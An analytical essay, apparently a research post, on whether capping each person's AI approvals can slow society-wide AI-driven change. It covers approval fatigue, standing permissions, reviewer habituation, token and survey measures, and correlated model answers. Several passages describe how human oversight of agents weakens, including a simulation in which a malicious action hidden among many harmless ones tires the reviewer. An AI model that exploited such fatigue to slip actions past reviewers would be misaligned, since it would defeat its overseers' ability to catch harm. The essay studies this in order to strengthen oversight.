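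Davidson, one of the three researchers who put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at about even, published his objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he labelled as rough notes. His main objection is that if AI does all the work, income goes to whoever owns the companies and the machines, and by default those owners are people. Power would then be extremely concentrated among a few humans, which he considers a serious danger but a different one from everyone losing power. Those few would also have honest AI advisers, if researchers have solved alignment, and strong reasons to agree on limits before they lost control themselves. He guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He ends by trying to build the strongest version of the argument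 he is criticizing, with about twenty competing AI companies and a public that comes to excuse AI's pursuit of its own aims. He finds it more convincing than he expected.

Davidson also argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they appear, whereas a sudden takeover may leave them no time to. This is a good reason to work on takeovers first, but it depends on the total rate of change being slow enough for people to notice a problem and act on it, which a cap on each operator does not guarantee.

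Human approval might still help against disempowerment by keeping firms dependent on people, which has little to do with speed. If the law required a person to decide every significant matter, firms would go on needing people, and the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve would partly survive. Competition works against this unless the rule binds everyone, and the approval has to express the person's own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied real conversations with chatbots, describes how approval can fail to do so. When teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less, important work can drift away from what people want even with a human on the team.

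### What a defender of the cap can claim

A defender of the cap may reply that it was never meant to govern how many people use AI. The best-known proposal of this kind supports that reply. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recounts that an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested a red line in 2024: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. This rule covers AI research, not adoption. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists meaningful human control among several possible restrictions on self-improvement, alongside close monitoring, enforced pauses and monthly speed limits on capability. Such a rule was not designed to slow a billion chatbot users, so its failure to do so is not a fair objection. It would still slow them a little, since better models reach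 the public only after laboratories have built them.

The rule works only if people review each improvement before the next one builds on it, both in systems a laboratory sells and in those it uses internally. Reviews must not get shorter as the volume of work rises, and each must cover a limited amount of change. That limit is already under strain because each Anthropic engineer now steers far more work than before. Approval must also be meaningful, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations* notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

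The strongest reply to the defender is that a laboratory, like a society, has many people approving changes at once. Suppose a thousand of its employees each review one change at a time and take five days over each. Every change waits five days, as the rule intends, but the laboratory still approves 200 changes a day. With 2,500 reviewers, it approves 500 a day. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. In the product formula, that growth increases *N*, which a limit on each person does not restrict.

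The comparison holds for work that divides easily, such as thousands of small improvements to code, but not for work where everyone waits for one thing. A laboratory's next model depends on its last one, so managers can require a single approval between the two, or slow training directly, however many people they employ. Society has no single point where change can be slowed this way, because a law firm in Leeds can adopt an AI system without waiting to see how it works in a hospital in Osaka.

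Even if labs stopped AI development completely, much of the society-wide change would still happen, because people have only begun to use existing models. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI capabilities stopped improving today. It says a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.

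## How much work a single approval lets through

If a company of 100 people can do the work of 1,000, each person is responsible for about ten times as much work. Limiting the number of approvals per person would not prevent this. Suppose a rule allows a programmer 20 approvals a day. If each approval covers a command that would have taken a minute to type and run, the rule lets through 20 minutes of work. If each covers a feature that would have taken a day, that becomes 20 days of work, and if each covers a week-long project, 100 working days. The programmer obeys the rule in all three cases. In the product formula, the rule limits *a*, but *s*, the size of an approval, can still grow.

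### How approvals get larger

Operators often have little say in how much one approval covers. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that carries out the actions the model chooses. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that the harness may include checkpoints where the agent needs approval to continue. When the harness's developers remove a checkpoint, the remaining approvals cover more work.

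Some agents, including the coding agent Devin, propose a plan and carry out all its steps after a single approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research papers and commercial products, lists this among the ways to reduce fatigue. Someone who reads a plan can catch a bad idea that would be invisible in any single command. But with a forty-step plan, the operator makes one decision instead of forty, and makes it before anyone has seen what the steps do.

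Operators can also approve actions that no agent has proposed yet. The coding agents GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI Codex let users approve an action once or grant a broader permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions. A cap on the number of approvals would count a standing permission once, however many actions the agent took under it. Several participants in the study also described agents that stayed inside the allowed workspace but did more than they had been asked to do.

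Even a single, specific approval can allow more than it seems to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The command is short and seems routine, but approving it lets through all the code in the file.

People can also put more into each item they submit for review. In software, that item is usually a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. A pull request can contain one line or ten thousand, so a limit on the number of pull requests would encourage programmers to combine them, much as a limit on patent filings encourages applicants to make each filing longer.

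Agents are also working longer between human messages. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of charts based on the company's 2025 staff study, shows that the number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose by 116 per cent. Over the same period, human messages per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1. A cap on messages would have become easier to meet even as the agents did more.

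Researchers track the growth of such runs with the "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against reading it as the time an agent can safely work unattended. Benchmark tasks are cleaner than real ones, and an operator who routinely handed over tasks of that length would have to reject half the results. Checking therefore becomes more important as runs get longer, and there is also more to check.

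### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Each approval lets through even more work when one person directs several agents at once. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) is a study of the company's own workforce based on employment and AI usage records, output measures, a staff survey, calendars, internal messages and 17 interviews. It reports that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

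A Korean-language summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), sets out some of the assumptions behind the ratio. Wilmers and colleagues counted only sessions that employees started themselves, so agents running on their own would add to the total. They added up the time of helper agents working in parallel and estimated human hours at 40 a week per employee. If employees worked 60 hours a week, the ratio would be four to one. An agent's hour also does not necessarily produce as much as a person's.

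The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. Non-technical staff would need half their working week. Hochstein's blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) gives the weekly figures by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent 40 hours a week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output.

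Automated tests can check much of the code, so people don't need to read all of that output. But checking code takes longer than reading it, and few people can judge unfamiliar code at 250 words a minute. Whatever the right number is, engineers at Anthropic cannot be reading most of what their agents write.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck. Hochstein notes that they do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so an engineer may be content to leave several waiting. Agents also make it hard to decide which request comes first. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as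 about a cut finger.

Employees responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as monitoring agents, writing instructions for them, or having one agent review another. In a sample of 2,000 chat summaries sorted by an automated classifier, meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of the work. Some meta-work helps people direct their attention to the right place, but some of it substitutes another model's review for their own.

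Output also rose, and by 2026 engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) per person as in December 2025. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at a company that tripled in size within a year, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, following each person over time. The adopters' output increased considerably after they started, but they chose when to start, possibly just as their workload was rising. Anthropic also sells the agents, and outsiders cannot check the results because it did not release the data. Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing ahead of an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

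### Why more requests can mean less scrutiny

A reviewer with two hours a day for checking can spend six minutes on each of 20 requests, or 36 seconds on each of 200. Approval fatigue reduces scrutiny further, because when nearly every request is harmless, reading one seldom changes the decision.

In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 290, the request gave the user too little information to judge the effect. Because the paper covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, but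 it does show that many small requests can lead a user to approve everything in advance.

Fatigue can also cause errors in tools that use a person's past decisions to predict which actions they would approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that treated those approvals as preferences would stop asking about actions that the user had approved without reading.

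Code review provides a longer record of how people respond to agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public software projects over seven months of 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects declined over the period.

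Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, because reviewers who merely came to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. That inference is weak, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and the researchers did not measure code quality. Even the most experienced reviewers withheld approval in more than half of their reviews.

The number of agents a person runs may matter more for review than whether AI wrote a particular change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. A second person formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a share that hardly changed from early 2024. For people who ran fleets of agents, the share fell below 30 per cent. Their review rate was only about 50 per cent before agents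 arrived, so agents don't explain the whole gap.

### The safest number of requests

It seems safest to send every action to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that this can let more danger through than a selective policy. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled each as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A guard program gave each action a risk score. It let actions below a threshold run and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability *r* depended on the number of requests *ℓ* already handled:

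*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity (*C*) of 25 makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, and from the 65th onwards catches only a fifth of the dangerous actions. A guard that sends the reviewer too few requests lets dangerous actions run without review, but sending too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions.

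| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In a second simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A cautious guard that sent 88 per cent of harmless actions to the reviewer tired the reviewer enough for the attack to succeed 40 per cent of the time. With a guard that sent only 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

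Turan acknowledges that the simulation assumes reviewers tire, so it cannot test whether real people tire this fast. A reviewer with enough capacity would do best by checking everything. The safest policy in the table still lets through a great deal, because the guard was poor at judging hard cases. The labels also reflect one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model play three types of reviewer, the pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

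The model leaves out an option that matters for the pace cap. The guard must either let an action run or send it to the reviewer, but a cap could also make the action wait. If the reviewer handled 25 requests a day and recovered overnight, a cap of 25 with everything else on hold would keep every review reliable, and the agent would need five days to get through 125 actions. This is how the safety case is supposed to work. But a firm that did not want to wait could let the other 100 actions run unchecked and still comply with a cap on approvals.

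### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, staff had come close to the target. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first and kept growing with use. With strict controls for the calendar month, the gain was about 50 per cent at the observed levels of use, and output doubled only after about nine months of use. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

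The pull requests also became larger, so counting them understates how much more code the company accepted. The load on each reviewer doubled. Within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without leaving a comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, and so did the rate of fixes after merging.

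A flat reversion rate is evidence about quality. If human reviewers had been stopping many changes that broke the product and had then stopped reading, colleagues would have had to undo more changes. Either automated reviewers caught those faults, or the new code had fewer of them, or the human reviewers had never caught many. Wilmers and colleagues also found that code written with an agent at Anthropic had similar deletion and reversion rates to code the same person wrote without one, in the same month and the same part of the codebase.

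The rate is much weaker evidence about review itself. Developers revert only the faults they notice, so the rate misses security holes that no attacker has found yet and working code that nobody on the team understands any more. Changes merged in the final month of the study also had little time to fail. Even if the rate stays the same, failures rise with the number of changes. If two changes in every hundred go wrong, a company that moves from 100 changes a month to 200 has four failures a month instead of two. Most of the extra changes stayed in place, so more change took effect, though merged changes still have to go through further steps before they are in a product that anyone uses.

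### Whether attention is a limit or a habit

These findings fit two interpretations. One is that human attention limits what firms get out of AI. Agents at Anthropic spend most of their session time waiting for people, and a company with unlimited access to AI tools needed ten months to double its output. The other is that people stop reading when the work piles up, so their attention no longer limits output. An engineer who spent one day a week on review in December 2025 would need all five days to review five times as much code with the same care. Anthropic's engineers did produce about five times as many commits, so they must have found much faster ways to review or begun to check less of each change.

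The time an agent spends waiting includes time waiting for instructions, so a person may keep limiting a firm's output by deciding what to do next long after they have stopped checking the work. Those decisions would still slow the firm down, but they would not provide the protection in the safety case, which depends on someone noticing a bad result.

Firms could test whether reviewers' attention still limits output by planting known faults in a sample of agents' changes and recording the share that reviewers catch as their workload grows. If that share holds steady and output stops growing once reviewers run out of time, attention is the limit. If the share falls while output keeps rising, attention no longer limits output. A firm could also require a minimum review time for randomly chosen teams. If those teams' output fell sharply, that would show that the other teams were working faster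 by skipping checks.

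## Counting how much AI a society uses

A firm can run such tests because it keeps a record of the changes its reviewers approve. Nobody keeps such a record for a whole country, so estimates of the total rate rely on cruder counts. AI companies publish how many people use their products and what a sample of those people ask for. Companies and officials publish token totals, which measure how much text models process. Survey researchers ask people and firms whether they use AI. Together these counts give a fair estimate of *N*, the number of operators in the product formula, and much poorer estimates of the other factors.

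### Company records

OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in late 2023, about 700 million in mid-2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. The number was tripling every year up to mid-2025, and has since grown by a little under 60 per cent a year. The net monthly gain has changed little, from about 30 million people in the earlier period to 36 million since, but the base is now much larger. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, workplace use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) reached about 44 per cent of American workers in a third of the time that personal computers took.

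OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines an active user as anyone who sent a message in the past seven days, so someone who asked for one soup recipe counts the same as someone who drafted contracts all week.

Researchers have to look at messages to see what people do with ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. An automated pipeline, designed to protect users' privacy, sorted a representative sample of messages by type of use. The sample held 1.1 million messages, chosen at random from those sent between June 2024 and July 2025, according to *More personal, less professional*, an AI Humanist newsletter article about the study.

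With a sample that large, the sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point for a type of use that makes up a tenth of all messages. Sorting the messages into categories causes larger errors. For example, a program cannot determine from "make this shorter" whether the writer is a lawyer with a contract or a student with a birthday speech. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared chat records of this kind with a survey that asks workers about their occupation and tasks, and found that classifications of the records tend to put too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations.

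The company's records also leave out many accounts. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), part of OpenAI's regular Signals updates, covers only the consumer plans. It omits the coding agent Codex and the products for businesses and schools, so OpenAI warns that it understates use at work and in education. This is a serious gap in measuring the total rate, because a programmer with an agent may let through a day's work with one approval. *From asking to doing* (2026), which has the same gap, reports that users at work are over twice as likely as users elsewhere to have ChatGPT carry out a task or produce something. The missing accounts therefore probably contain a larger share of uses that change something than the counted ones.

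The June update includes a rare measurement of how individual use grows. Six months after signing up, users sent 50 per cent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI took a 0.1 per cent sample of users who joined between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, and used a classifier to sort their messages into 53 categories. It excluded users under 18, banned users and anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days. Because the data end on 31 May, only people who joined by the end of November had been users for six months, so the 50 per cent figure covers only about six weeks of sign-ups. If approvals rise with messages, the figure still suggests that *a*, the number of approvals per person, was rising along with *N*. The average across all users may have risen less, since each month's newcomers start at a lower level.

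Anthropic publishes similar data in the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers how people use its model Claude in every US state and in hundreds of occupations. The index separates people who collaborate with Claude from people who delegate to it. This distinction matters for the size of an approval because a person who delegates accepts a finished piece of work instead of shaping it along the way. But the index covers only one company's users, and a share of chats doesn't measure how much work people approved in each one.

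### Token totals

Token totals have grown far faster than the number of users. Jing (2026), in *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute as demand surges*, reports that Google's monthly total rose 330-fold in two years, from about 9.7 trillion tokens to more than 3.2 quadrillion, or about 107 trillion a day. On average, the total doubled roughly every three months.

OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to whichever company's model they choose. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts its volume at more than a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's own service for developers was handling about 8.6 trillion. By early September 2026, OpenRouter was handling 137 trillion a week, or nearly 20 trillion a day, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). That was 20 times its level at the start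 of the year. Growth at that rate would undo a one-off cut of 95 per cent in about eight months. Some of the growth may come from developers who switched from other services, which would not raise the world's total.

TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports an official Chinese figure of 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, cited by Wei Liang, deputy head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The total was about 100 billion a day in early 2024, so it grew 1,400-fold in a little over two years.

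None of these totals counts actions. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to finish a task. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of the work, half of them written by the model and half returned by the tools it uses. Before each step the model reads the whole record again, starting with 1,000 tokens of instructions. Over *n* steps it reads

1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens, which comes to 820,000 for 40 steps. It writes only 20,000. The operator approves the result once, and the task adds 840,000 tokens to the total, as much as 1,680 chatbot exchanges of 500 tokens each. An agent that works for 80 steps processes almost four times as many tokens as one that works for 40, though it has taken only twice as many steps. As runs get longer, then, the token total rises faster than the amount of work done. Providers can store the text that a model rereads, which makes it cheaper to process, but they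 generally still count it.

Other tokens come from text that users didn't ask to see. Models that reason at length write working notes before they answer, which add to the total even if the user never opens them. An agent can also call other models, so one instruction from a user can set off many calls, as TechNode notes.

Google's AI summaries also complicate the count because they appear at the top of search results without people asking for them. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* calculates that an earlier Google total of 150 to 200 million tokens a second would be about 1,000 tokens per search if Google used them all for search, which it does not. The article suggests that Google probably shows the same generated summary to thousands of people. If so, a few hundred tokens could influence thousands of decisions, and the token total would understate the effect on the world.

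### China's total against the world's

Published totals can also contradict each other. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts China's usage at more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June. In November, *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (Amir, 2026) reported an estimate that the whole world generates about 5 billion tokens a second, or 432 trillion a day, which is less than China's total five months earlier.

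The two figures can both be right if they count different things. TechNode describes China's figure as a measure of aggregate processing, which includes everything the models read, and notes that agents repeatedly retrieve information and read context. The world figure is for tokens that AI generates, which could mean only the text that models write. If models in China write one token for every nine they read, China generates about 50 trillion of its 500 trillion tokens a day, well within the world total of 432 trillion. The world's chips could also have produced that total, which is about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the chips available at the end of 2025 could serve between 0.5 billion and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on how much text each request makes the model read.

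But writers use "generate" loosely. Jing calls Google's total "token generation", although Google reports tokens processed. If the 5 billion a second (about 430 trillion a day) includes text that models read, it cannot be a complete count, because China's 500 trillion and Google's 107 trillion already add up to more than 600 trillion a day. Those two figures overlap little, since Google's main products are mostly unavailable in China. *AI token demand shattering forecasts*, by the investment research firm I/O Fund, has the same problem. It estimates that 300 to 370 trillion tokens a day were processed worldwide in mid-2026.

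The Chinese figure may also be flawed. A rise from 140 to 500 trillion in three months equals more than 160-fold growth a year, while Google's total grew about 18-fold a year. Some of the jump may be real, since Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2. But officials may also have widened what they count between March and June, and neither TechNode report explains how they collect the data. Most likely, the Chinese total covers text read and written while the world total covers only text written, in which case nobody can calculate China's share of the world's AI use from the two.

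### Surveys of workers

Surveys avoid these problems by asking people directly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask about AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, weighted to match the population. They ask employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then whether they use it outside their job. Anyone who answers yes to either counts as a user. Their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) shows the share of users rising from 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share who use it for work rose from 33.3 to 45.2 per cent, according to the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

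In the adoption tracker's latest wave, from August 2026, the share of people using generative AI fell to 60.8 per cent for any purpose and 40.5 per cent for work. The work figure fell by almost five points. With 5,000 to 6,000 people in a typical wave, chance alone would rarely move it by more than two or three, so the drop is probably not due to chance alone. Either some workers stopped using AI over the summer, or the people who answered in August differed from those who answered in May in a way that the weights did not correct. The work figure also dipped once before, in late 2024, and then rose for six quarters in a row.

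Other surveys over the same months found instead that AI use rose. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos in which the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports an Edison Research survey in which weekly use rose from 52 per cent in February to 65 per cent in May. That survey had only about 1,000 respondents, according to SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), but a 13-point rise is too large to be chance.

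Most people who want to use AI may already do so, and may now be using it more often. The number of operators would then level off while each one's use kept rising, and a cap on each person would restrain more of the growth than before. But in the survey of workers, the share of all work hours in which people used generative AI also fell, from 6.3 per cent in the spring to 5.3 per cent in August. Any rise in how often people use AI would then have to be happening mainly outside work.

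Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. In February 2026 Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults, and 38 per cent of those with jobs said they used chatbots for tasks at work. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Pew's research, puts the share of workers who use AI in their jobs at 21 per cent. Some people presumably ask a chatbot an occasional work question without thinking of themselves as using AI in their job.

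People also come across AI without counting themselves as users. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports Pew's finding that 60 per cent of adults read the AI summaries in search results, while only 49 per cent use chatbots. So at least 11 per cent of adults read these summaries without using a chatbot. They add to Google's token total but would say no if a survey asked whether they use chatbots.

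### Surveys of firms

Surveys of firms disagree by even more. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses about AI. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the last part of the question to "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate rose almost at once from about 10 to 17 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The rise came from firms that used AI for marketing, accounts or administration, which the old question had missed. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the payments company Ramp, had criticised the old wording as confusing and cited Ramp's own spending records, in which 46.6 per cent of businesses use AI. However, Ramp's customers are probably not typical of American business.

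European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask which they use. In their data, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is about five times the share that use it in production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to American data from early 2025 and predicted that 34 per cent of firms used AI for any purpose. The new American question produced a rate half as high, possibly because the European list reminds people of tools they would otherwise forget.

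The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of US businesses using AI at 17 to 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, and the share expecting to use it within six months at 20 to 23 per cent. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives a rate of 19.8 per cent on 3 May, and 39.7 per cent in the information sector.

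These rates give a shop with two employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. If nine firms have four employees each, a tenth has 364, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10 per cent of firms have adopted AI, but 91 per cent of employees work at a firm that has. The table compares the American surveys.

| Who answered, and about what | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, on whether their firm uses any of seven categories of AI (weighted by employees) | November 2025 | 78% |
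| Employees, on using AI at work | February 2026 | 50% |
| Workers, on using generative AI for their job | First quarter of 2026 | 43% |
| Workers, on using chatbots for tasks at work | February 2026 | 38% |
| Businesses, on using AI in any function (weighted by employees) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Businesses, on using AI in any function (each counted once) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |

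Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees. Of these, 50 per cent used AI, but only 13 per cent used it every day.

In the note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026), a Federal Reserve economist, attributes most of the gap between the executives' answers and the Census rate to the mix of firms and the weights. Large firms adopt AI more often, and the executive survey both samples more of them and gives them more weight. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate only from 18 to 32 per cent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the gap must have other causes, so Allen's other explanations look more important than he suggests. The executives chose from a list that included robotics and autonomous vehicles, and they may feel pressure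 to report that their firms use AI. About a tenth of the Census respondents said they did not know.

The most useful survey questions for estimating the total rate are about hours, because a yes-or-no question counts someone who uses AI once a month the same as someone who uses it all day. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports workers' own estimates that AI saved 1.6 per cent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The August figure was 2.1 per cent, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week averaged across all workers, including those who never use AI. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) helps explain why the figure is so low. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40 per cent of occupations.

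### What nobody counts

The available measures have grown at very different speeds.

| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| China's daily tokens | Early 2024 to March 2026 | 1,400-fold |
| Google's monthly tokens | Two years to mid-2026 | 330-fold |
| OpenRouter's weekly tokens | January to early September 2026 | 20-fold |
| OpenAI's weekly users | Late 2023 to September 2026 | 12-fold |
| Share of US work hours in which people use AI | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 1.5-fold |
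| Share of US work hours saved by AI | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 1.4-fold |

AI-driven change appears to grow explosively when measured in tokens and slowly when measured in hours saved, but both measures are biased. Token totals grow when agents reread their own notes. Estimates of hours saved depend on what people remember and believe, and they leave out work nobody would have done without AI, such as a report a manager would never have had time to commission. They also miss much of what an agent does while its operator is busy with something else.

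The total rate depends on how many approvals people make and how much each one changes, and no instrument measures either. Published message counts are a poor substitute because they are consistent with very different totals. In mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day. If one in ten led someone to accept a piece of work worth five minutes of labour, the total would be about 21 million hours a day. If half did, and each piece was worth half an hour, the total would be 625 million hours a day, 30 times as much.

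Companies that sell agents could fill part of the gap. Their software can record when it asks for permission, whether the user agrees and what the agent does next, so they could publish the number of requests, the share that users accept and the number of actions that follow each acceptance, including actions under a standing permission. They could estimate the size of an approval from the time a skilled person would have needed for the same work. They could also check a sample of the work some weeks later to see how much had lasted, as He and colleagues did with code at one company.

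Ordinary chatbot use is harder to measure because approval usually happens outside the software. Suppose two people ask ChatGPT whether they should leave their jobs, read the answer and close the window. If one resigns the next morning and the other does nothing, OpenAI's records show no difference between them.

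## When millions of users get their answers from the same few models

Suppose that a million undecided people ask ChatGPT on the same day whether to leave their jobs. If each tossed a coin instead, the number resigning would rarely differ from 500,000 by more than 1,000. Their decisions would be independent, so the differences would largely cancel. If the chatbot happens to encourage leaving that day, they cancel much less. The product formula gives the same total in both cases, because the same number of people accept the same amount of advice, but in the second case more of the total is change in one direction.

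### The effective number of independent users

The correlation between two people's choices, written ρ (rho), is 0 when one choice gives no information about the other and 1 when the two always match. If *N* people have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their choices varies as much as the average of a smaller number of fully independent people:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from setting two variances equal. If a single choice has variance σ², the average of *n* independent choices has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of choices has correlation ρ, the average of *N* choices has variance σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. Solving for *n* gives the effective number of independent choices. Survey statisticians use the same formula to account for neighbours who give similar answers.

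With a billion users and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective number is about 100.

| Average correlation | 100 users | 10,000 users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.001 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

In a large population the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so extra users add almost nothing to it.

Two users who compared their decisions would never notice a correlation of 0.01. It would arise if everyone were evenly torn and a model shifted everyone's chance of saying yes by five percentage points, all up or all down, with nobody knowing which in advance. Among a billion such decisions, the number of yeses would then typically be 50 million above or below half. If the decisions were independent, it would typically be within about 16,000 of half.

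A shared bias always pushes in the same direction, and the effective number does not measure it. If a model always makes people one percentage point more likely to say yes, it changes ten million decisions in a billion, however slowly each person works. If a cap on each operator's pace halved the number of decisions, the model would change half as many, but still one in a hundred.

If a thousand people resign by mistake and a thousand others stay by mistake, the errors may cancel out in the national statistics, but all two thousand people have still made a mistake.

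### How alike the answers are

Researchers have studied the correlation indirectly, by measuring how closely models' answers resemble each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They chose 100 and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. A program turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and random pairs from the whole collection of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

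In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

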